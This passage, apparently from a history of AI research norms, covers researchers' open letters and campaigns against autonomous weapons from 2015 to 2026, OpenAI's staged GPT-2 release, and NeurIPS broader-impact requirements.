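Selman was reporting his own impression and gave no figures for his "good fraction", but he was well placed to notice a change. He attributed it to events in the laboratory, with unprecedented commercial interest as a further factor. More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but he said they had reached "no consensus on what should be done about this". The biologists of 1975 had been able to contain their experiments physically and ban a few of them, but AI's dangerous uses shared their underlying technology with harmless ones. Face recognition was already in use, and a driverless car needs much of the autonomy that a weapon does. Selman hoped for safeguards inside the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour,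 which researchers could develop without legislation. He thought the AI community might agree on only one prohibition, a ban on developing autonomous lethal drones.

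## What did researchers' campaigns of 2015 to 2019 win?

Selman's guess about a ban on lethal drones fits what AI researchers did over the next few years. They signed open letters, drew up principles, boycotted a university and petitioned an employer. They asked for more research and responsible conduct when the subject was AI in general, but when it was weapons they asked for a ban or told an institution to stop.

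### Requests about AI in general

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed. Its signers recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and attached a list of topics ranging from computer security to law and economics. They were addressing other researchers and, implicitly, research funders, and did not ask governments for new rules.

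More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. Among them were Hinton, Hassabis, Oren Etzioni, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. People with different views could sign because the letter didn't commit them to an estimate of the danger. It also drew funding within days, when Elon Musk, another signer, gave $10 million for research grants. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described the gift as money to carry out the letter's request.

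Two years later the institute invited researchers and executives to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, and the participants agreed on 23 principles. Several thousand AI researchers signed them, according to Belfield. One principle, in the text reproduced by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". This made contact with government part of a researcher's proper conduct, a real change from leaving policy to other people. But "exchange" covers both answering an official's factual question and campaigning for a law, so a researcher could accept the principle and keep almost any policy role. Other groups then published more than a dozen sets of principles. A 2023 California resolution, hosted on LegiScan, lists all 23 Asilomar principles, but such resolutions impose no duties on anyone.

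### Demands about weapons

On 28 July 2015 Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced a much more demanding letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This meant weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones did not count, because humans choose their targets.

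The signers conceded that replacing soldiers with machines might reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines, but they thought it would also make going to war easier. They most feared an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so they would be cheap to mass-produce and would eventually reach terrorists and dictators. Only states could agree to the ban the signers wanted, so they were demanding international law.

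The campaigners next targeted a university. In early 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a defence AI centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and local media reported that the centre would develop armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. Walsh organised a boycott in which more than 50 researchers from 30 countries declared that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Fortune (2018) reported that Hinton was one of them. Eight months later, he told WIRED that he was not an expert on social policy.

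The letter came out on 4 April. The Engineer quoted the president's reply that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) recorded that the boycott was over by 9 April. It is hard to say how much this changed. KAIST had vehemently denied any such plan when Times Higher Education contacted it for *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, so the promise may not have required it to change its plans. The signers had not asked it to close the centre or drop Hanwha. But in less than a week they obtained a public commitment that other people could later hold the university to.

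Google was harder to persuade. In March 2018 its staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it only supplied image recognition. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* describes a second letter, in which hundreds of academics supported the employees. The academics wanted Google to end the contract, develop no military technology, and renounce autonomous weapons and support efforts to ban them.

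In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI Principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Google had met the employees' main demand but remained free to do military work that did not involve weapons. Its London AI laboratory, DeepMind, went further that year, as did several senior researchers, including Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean. They signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

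Of these campaigns, Maven offers the best evidence that researchers' beliefs changed a safety norm. The protest came before Google's decision, the protesters can be identified by name, and Google gave up revenue. However, managers who fear losing staff have a commercial reason to give way, so the outcome is much better evidence of the employees' beliefs than of their managers'. Some employees already doubted that the method would last. Later in 2018, during a protest against a censored search engine for China, two of them wrote in an email quoted by Belfield that organising against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

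### Why weapons were the exception

The signers of the weapons letter gave one reason themselves, writing that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so, which might create a public backlash and deprive society of AI's benefits. A year later, the AI100 panel also worried about public alarm, and took it as a reason for caution about regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a ban on the most frightening use would protect the reputation of other AI work without burdening it as a general law would. Gieryn would recognise this as boundary-work, since it places weapons outside the field's proper business.

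The usual objections to regulating AI also had little force here. Regulators can define a weapon that picks its own targets without defining intelligence. A weapons ban governs a use of AI, which is how the AI100 panel wanted governments to proceed. The letter's signers thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", so the danger did not seem remote. A ban would also not delay beneficial uses of AI such as cancer tests.

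There were also precedents, and the letter's signers pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Diplomats also had a forum for negotiation. States had already dealt with landmines and blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and its members had agreed in late 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. AI in general had no equivalent forum.

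The comparison with chemistry is imperfect, though, because an inspector can look for nerve gas, while a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Maven raised a similar problem, since software that recognises objects in drone footage is not itself a weapon but can help somebody choose a target.

### Letters and diplomats

The treaty campaign has moved slowly. By spring 2018, 26 countries supported some form of ban. In September 2026, eleven years after the letter, ministers at a forum in New York were still urging states to start negotiating a binding agreement that November.

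Kerstin Vignard, who worked at the United Nations' disarmament research institute, was an early critic of the researchers' approach. In *Manifestos and open letters*, Vignard (2018) wrote that few national delegations to the talks included technical experts, and that few scientists attended unless they were invited to speak, although the meetings were unusually open to observers. Researchers knew things that diplomats needed to know, such as how a system that works in testing can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, or how an enemy can feed it misleading data. But officials could easily dismiss a warning from a distance as advocacy. She thought legal scholars had done better by setting out the particular questions that autonomy raised under humanitarian law.

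Vignard drew a parallel with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which 11 eminent signers, most of them scientists, warned of nuclear war. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where for decades scientists met people with experience of government and the military, though many people would say it did little for disarmament directly. In Pielke's terms, Vignard wanted more science arbiters and honest brokers and fewer issue advocates.

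Her criticism is fair to most of the signers but not to all the organisers. Belfield found that members of the campaign talked privately with diplomats and anticipated the positions of different delegations well. The letters also gave diplomats a reason to listen to the campaign's members. Better advice might not have produced a treaty. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a state that wants these weapons can block a ban even if it understands them well.

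### Belfield's two explanations

Belfield's 2020 paper, written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is the fullest attempt to explain why the campaigns succeeded as far as they did. He had ties to the campaigns through CSER, whose founders had signed the Puerto Rico letter, as its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced. He defined the AI community broadly, including graduate students and campaigners as well as researchers, and gave two explanations for its influence.

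One was persuasion. Belfield treated the community as an epistemic community in Haas's sense and used the political scientist Mai'a Cross's five conditions that help such groups persuade. First, the issue is prominent and uncertain, so officials want help. Second, the experts have access to decision-makers and some understanding of how they think. Third, there is respected data, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions. Fourth, the experts arrive early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical. Fifth, the experts are credible and more united than their opponents.

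Belfield thought AI researchers met all five reasonably well. The data were a weak spot, because nobody could measure the humanitarian harm of weapons that armies had not yet deployed. His claim of unity is more convincing for weapons than for AI in general, where researchers had agreed on little beyond the value of more research. Vignard had noted that even on weapons, the worried scientists were the most vocal and others were unconvinced.

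The other explanation was bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side through a dispute and to withstand it oneself. Belfield assessed this using five conditions from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis. Google's products needed constant maintenance and depended on public goodwill, so a dispute could hurt the company quickly. Its skilled workers were hard to replace. Demand for them exceeded supply, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. They were also willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers overall. Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

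In an appendix, Belfield added the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed before anything can change. Managers and the American government seemed to think they could decide the question of military AI between themselves, but Maven showed that employees also had a veto.

He expected the subject to become less new and the terms of debate to harden, and he thought the area might become more political. As a result, he wrote, "the window of influence may be shrinking", though he thought it unlikely to close. Universities were training more specialists, which could weaken each one's position unless demand kept up. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might also feel less loyalty to a common cause.

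### After 2020

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an update that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis later said that nothing had changed about the principles, a contradiction that the former DeepMind scientist Alex Turner pointed out to his colleagues. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports Hassabis's reasoning that companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. This does not explain why the company had to drop the limits altogether, though it is a serious argument for military work and many engineers accept it.

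The larger test came a year later, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to drop contract terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared its products a supply-chain risk and the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

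Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. An open letter urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. It had more than 200 signatures by 27 February, according to Axios's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, The Decoder reported. Dean joined employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

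OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. After staff protests, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This is roughly what Belfield's account predicts for a company that depends on public goodwill.

In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite opposition from employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, and that the total later reached about a thousand. About 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.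 Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that Google could not enforce these limits.

Belfield was right about the direction of change, and some of his conditions help to explain it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that managers now hoped AI might replace engineers. Google had also closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, the sort of tools Belfield had listed as resources for organising. Threatening to leave had lost much of its force too, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so dissenting engineers had fewer other employers to turn to.

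Belfield did not foresee how far the government would go. He had treated it as a party whose agreement companies needed, and expected politics to make officials harder to persuade. In 2018 Google lost some contracts by refusing. After the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, a company that refused might also lose business with military contractors, a far greater threat than a staff petition. Comparing 2018 with 2026 therefore can't show on its own that employees had lost power, because companies also stood to lose more business by giving in to them.

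Turner, by contrast, thought Google could lose 100 ordinary engineers without much trouble, but not a handful of people who were almost impossible to replace. He tried to get Dean to threaten to resign. Because the contract had no binding limits, he guesses that Dean never did. If he is right, nobody has tested the theory. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) placed it amid wider troubles at the laboratory.

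Turner was also disappointed by the field's best-known figures. By his account, Russell agreed at a February conference to seek a statement from the safety association he led, but none appeared, and Bengio's office declined to make one. The association had warned Turner that there might not be time. Its silence still fits badly with Belfield's picture of a united community. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute did speak out, saying that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and calling on lawmakers to put the limits into law.

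The victory of 2018 had partly survived. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that its employees' support for Anthropic in court had added to their worries. The unenforceable language in Google's contract is also a trace of the norm. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a company that felt no obligation to limit these uses would have had little reason to mention them.

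Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of belief because the company lost business over it, although a reputation for principle can attract customers and recruits. Management made the decision, so it is weak evidence of staff bargaining power. The legal result is mixed. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

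Some Google employees tried to strengthen their bargaining position, and others left. DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise over the military contracts, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The vote addresses the weakness Belfield had found in the structure of bargaining. Turner resigned in June. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, followed in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. Non-disclosure agreements remain an obstacle to speaking out. According to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but had decided to speak because she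 did not think stating facts was criticism.

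## How did social consequences become part of publishing AI research?

The campaigners of 2015 to 2019 had to persuade employers and diplomats. Researchers can change what goes into a scientific paper more easily, because they run the conferences and review the submissions themselves. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, required every author to discuss the social consequences of their work. The people who first proposed this, two years earlier, had foreseen much of the trouble it would cause.

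### A request to reviewers

Brent Hecht of Northwestern University chaired the Future of Computing Academy, a group of young computer scientists within the Association for Computing Machinery. The group published its proposal in a blog post in March 2018, which later reappeared as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). The group complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work and left out the harms, as if medical researchers reported a treatment's benefits and ignored its side effects. It wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider all reasonable impacts, "both positive and negative", and support their claims with references. Authors would also have to address any relevant harm that the media had covered at any length. The group said reviewers could apply this standard to the next paper they reviewed,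 without waiting for permission.

Hecht and colleagues thought a sound paper should be published even if it did more harm than good, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it hard to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does. They also wanted authors to describe technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. For example, the inventor of a new system for crowdwork, which splits jobs into small online tasks that often pay very little, might call for minimum-wage laws that cover such work. In Pielke's terms this is issue advocacy, and anonymous reviewers would have requested some of it from people who had never wanted to be advocates.

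They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use an invention. They answered that researchers already predict benefits when applying for grants, so researchers cannot credibly claim that harms are unforeseeable. This argument works against authors who claim benefits, but an author could avoid it by claiming none. They also expected some authors to use stock phrases, but thought even that would be better than silence. Hecht was blunter in a 2018 article that Currier reposted, warning that people might come to judge computing researchers unfavourably, as they do researchers in the oil and tobacco industries.

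### The GPT-2 experiment

The next test concerned what researchers release rather than what they write. On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could produce several coherent paragraphs on a topic. Its developers included Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), they said they would publish a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withhold the full one, because they feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They knew other groups could reproduce the model, and mainly hoped to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

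AI researchers routinely share their software and expect others to do the same, as Shevlane notes in his Oxford dissertation, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, and many were annoyed when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively. They said the model was nothing special, mainly a larger version of one OpenAI had already published, and they suspected a bid for publicity. Howard thought they had missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. But he calculated that anyone with about $100,000 could train a copy. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford that, while small organisations that might build defences could not. On the other hand, releasing the model without warning would leave nobody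 time to prepare. He admitted that he did not know what OpenAI should do.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, was more certain. VentureBeat reported her view that the decision hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from copying the model. Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued more generally, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, that destructive technologies differ from deceptive ones. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear materials because knowing about the bomb protects nobody from fallout. But deception loses much of its power once people know what is possible, which Zhang thought was why society had survived Photoshop. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people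 had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also works better for a single doctored photograph than for a flood of automated messages, which can ruin a forum without convincing anyone.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, from a version with 124 million parameters (the numerical weights a model learns in training) to the full version with 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied how extremists might misuse the model, how to detect its output, how readers responded to it and what biases it had. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. On online forums, they found some people discussing misuse but few with the skill to carry it out, and they attributed the discussion to the publicity that followed OpenAI's announcement.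 They could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, the users Howard most feared, so it is hard to tell whether the caution worked or the model was never very dangerous.

The experiment did better as an attempt to start a norm. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model, and Hugging Face withheld one of its own models. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that anyone could, and wrote about their view of responsible publication. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the Brown students' explanation is also some evidence of a norm, since people do not usually justify ignoring an expectation that nobody holds. By the time OpenAI released the full model,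 others had released larger ones, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

The norm weakened once there was serious money in language models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a 98-page report that left out the model's size, training data and methods. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and safety. Jacobs's difficulty with separating ideas from interests applies here, because a company that wanted secrecy only for profit could have given the same reasons. Zhang had hoped that 2019 would not be the year the field began to close. On 31 January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the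 wrong side of history" about releasing models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed (Willison 2025). Control over what staff may publish has since also become a dispute inside companies.

### The rule of 2020

The organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS conference told authors to include a statement of the "potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, both good and bad. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the requirement did not apply.

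While researchers argued about the new rule on Twitter that February, Joseph Redmon announced that he had stopped working on computer vision. He had created YOLO, a fast and very popular program for detecting objects in images, and he said he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. He added that for most of graduate school he had believed the myth that science is apolitical. Redmon gave up a successful career in the field, so there is little reason to doubt he was sincere. But YOLO remained available, and other programmers published new versions within months, much as the missile engineers could get Wiener's paper from the government. In Hirschman's terms this was exit, but a field of research has no management to notice when someone leaves.

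There is strong evidence that Hecht's proposal led to the NeurIPS rule. The proposal came first, and Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference's website directed authors to it. The organisers also adopted the distinctive part of the proposal, its demand that researchers discuss harms. American science funders had asked applicants about "broader impacts" for years, but in a way that invited them to list benefits. Public anxiety about AI probably explains why the organisers acted in 2020, but not why they chose this rule, and there is no obvious commercial motive for it.

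NeurIPS adopted only part of the proposal. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and nobody suggested telling hiring committees about it. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the rule with the review boards that approve experiments on people. Those boards consider a narrow set of harms, mostly to the participants, before an experiment starts, whereas NeurIPS asked about a much wider set after the work was finished. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that a statement written that late could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

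The organisers introduced a separate ethics review that had more force. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was otherwise strong, a group of ethics advisers assessed it. In 2020, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote their statements or removed problematic data. Few papers were affected, but reviewers who know that a paper can fail on ethical grounds may read every paper a little differently. Other conferences had also found such decisions hard. In 2015 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, considered a study of censorship that had tested websites through thousands of people's browsers without their consent. After long debate they published it with a note at the top about the ethical problem.

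### "If I liked writing fiction"

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people online, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. The great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75 percent of the submitters believed that nobody had taken it into account, and almost 90 percent thought it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others called it a bureaucratic constraint or a burden on already overworked people, and some did not feel qualified. Fifty-six percent said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44 percent said it was. Because the sample was small and self-selected, the survey is weak evidence of what the thousands of other authors thought, and is more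 useful as a record of the kinds of complaint people had.

Hinton had said in 2018 that he was not qualified to judge social consequences, and Prunkl and colleagues took the same complaint from other researchers seriously. They noted that nobody would ask an ethicist to add a paragraph on whether a computer can efficiently calculate fairness, and that asking a computer scientist to add one on ethics could make ethics look trivial. They described a British experiment that required nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, none mentioned future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

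Machine-learning researchers know some things that specialists in ethics do not, such as where a method tends to fail and what else it could do. This suggests that researchers could supply the technical half of the answer and ethics specialists the other half, but few authors tried this. About 84 percent of the submitters in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey wrote the statement without help from anyone other than their co-authors.

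### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference's proceedings. Their average length was 169 words. About 10 percent of authors effectively opted out, including a quarter of those working on theory but only 1 percent of those working on the social aspects of machine learning. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy consumption. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis, and a laboratory that can assign several people to a statement will write a better one than a doctoral student on a tight deadline.

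Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors were candid about harms. On average, synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37 percent of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". The researchers called this measure crude, and it is, because someone can describe a danger without using any of the listed words. They also found that 13 percent of the papers had an author at Google and about a third had authors from both companies and universities, so employers' views of what was safe to admit could have affected many statements.

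Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. Efficiency came up most often, in 30 percent of them, followed by bias in 24 percent, robustness in 21 percent and privacy in 19 percent. The environment appeared in 10 percent and jobs in about 6 percent. Many authors answered a question about society by describing a strength of their algorithm, such as its speed, and did not always explain who would benefit from it. Some described only benefits. Others added a stock sentence at the end, such as a warning that military forces might use the method, which applied equally to any method of its kind.

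Some authors also made specific and uncomfortable admissions. In one statement, researchers who had developed a system for planning community health workers' visits wrote that it might encourage clinics to replace the workers with automated calls. About a quarter of the statements named someone who should act to prevent harm, including engineers, companies, other researchers and policymakers, and one group of authors said they welcomed regulation to protect privacy. So the rule led a few authors to take a position on public policy, as Hecht had wanted, though it is easy to welcome regulation in general.

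Abeba Birhane and her co-authors studied what researchers wrote when nobody asked them about society. They coded more than 3,500 sentences, for the values they expressed, from 100 of the most highly cited papers published at NeurIPS and its sister conference ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Two people coded 40 percent of the papers, and Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports substantial agreement between them. An early version of the study found that 87 percent of the papers valued performance, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). In the version published in 2022, 15 percent of the papers connected their work to a need in society, and only 1 percent discussed its potential for harm.

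### Beliefs or only text?

The difference between 1 percent and the statements of 2020 is large, even if famous papers are not typical. It shows that authors will write about harm when a conference tells them to, but not whether any of them came to think differently. Nobody measured the same researchers' beliefs before and after, and most authors wrote the statement too late to change the project. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said the thinking was the most valuable part, and one said the rule "forces researchers to reflect". But those respondents supported the requirement and may have been inclined to reflect anyway.

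Better evidence would come from what researchers did next, such as dropping a project or discussing harms at a conference that did not require it. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested following the statements over several years and interviewing their authors, but the organisers ended the experiment before anyone could follow the statements for that long. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that first-year results for a rule with little guidance are a poor measure of what it might have achieved. Judging from the available evidence, the rule probably changed the text of most papers and the thinking of a small minority of authors.

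A norm can hold without everyone believing in it, though. In 2021 the new organisers, after consulting authors, dropped the compulsory section because people wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist that covered many kinds of good practice and included a question about whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. In one way this was a retreat, because a discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which the 2020 statement had not. Authors got an extra page, but they could fill it with more results. However, authors who had written nothing about harm now had to say so.

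The conference has since added to the checklist. It also has a code of ethics, which it announced in April 2023, a date recorded in the references of *Making Intelligence* (2022), a paper on benchmarks that its authors later updated. The rules for 2025 reject any submission without a completed checklist. Authors must state whether their work follows the code, whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society, and whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models at high risk of misuse, for which language models are one of the examples. They may answer "no" or "not applicable" if they give a reason. Ethics reviewers still examine the papers that technical reviewers flag. The question about safeguards is the one OpenAI raised with GPT-2, and in this modest form it now reaches every author at the conference. (In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, 59 percent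 favoured some kind of pre-publication review.)

ICML, by contrast, made an impact statement compulsory in 2024. Authors with nothing particular to report may use a sentence from the instructions to state that their work has many potential consequences for society, none of which needs highlighting. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to write boilerplate, but had not expected a conference to provide it.

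### Should a conference have a view on policy?

All these rules concern an author's own paper. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford made a more ambitious proposal in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He argued that governments already have ways to get evidence about AI, and that the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it well, but that nobody has a process for getting scientists to agree on what it means. He thought NeurIPS was the best place for one because it has the standing and brings the most researchers together. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

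Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who work in three groups and reach conclusions by discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they say so in a standard vocabulary tied to numerical probabilities. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which in Pielke's scheme makes it an arbiter or a broker rather than an advocate. For NeurIPS, Bommasani suggested trials that would take few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of opinion before and after.

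Bommasani chose two topics on which policymakers need technical help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, which someone has to define. President Biden's executive order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and researchers disagree about whether such thresholds identify dangerous models. Both are better topics for a conference than whether governments should regulate AI. He acknowledges a harder problem. Critics of the IPCC say that its search for agreement favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the answers. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest, but this conflict would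 involve the whole institution rather than the reviewer of a single paper.

Bommasani believes that a sizeable fraction of the NeurIPS community would say that policy is not the conference's job. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy, that peer review is itself a way of forming scientific consensus, and that the conference's scope has always grown. He cites a May 2025 New York Times essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, as an example of the wish to separate computer science from policy.

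Barak's essay, *How About We Don't Bring Our Whole Selves to the Classroom* (2025), is a curious choice because it is about university teaching, mainly in the aftermath of the Hamas attack of October 2023, and does not mention AI conferences. Barak had attended a vigil, helped to organise an open letter and joined a Harvard task force on antisemitism, but he had not raised any of this in class. When two students, one active in a Jewish organisation and one in a Muslim organisation, asked for leniency with their coursework, he refused both. He does teach the policy questions that arise from computer science, and his cryptography students read former National Security Agency officials as well as the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto".

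Barak's general argument is relevant to Bommasani's proposal. He wrote that science can show that vaccines work but can't settle whether governments should make them compulsory, and that academics who claim authority over such decisions lose the public's trust without gaining influence. He noted that a majority of Republicans had confidence in higher education a decade ago and that only 20 percent did in 2024. He did not show that activism by academics caused the fall, and he acknowledged that most academics pursue no political agenda. But he wanted academics to regain that trust because he thought policy on AI and other subjects should rest on facts and science. He is also involved with AI himself. According to his website, he has worked at both Harvard and OpenAI since the autumn of 2025 and teaches AI safety.

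Barak and Bommasani therefore agree more than the citation suggests, since both want scientists to supply evidence and let others decide. They could still disagree about how much a conference can endorse before it is making the decision itself. A working group could report how well computing power predicts a model's abilities. But to recommend a threshold, it would have to judge how many harmless models the law should burden to catch a dangerous one, and by Barak's reasoning the public should make that judgement.

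## Why did prominent researchers begin to warn the public in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in AI concluded that their own growing worry was important evidence that the public lacked. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Both now said that AI might overtake human intelligence within about 20 years and that nobody knew how to control it if it did. Researchers and executives also signed two public appeals, one in March and one in May.

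### Hinton's argument about copies

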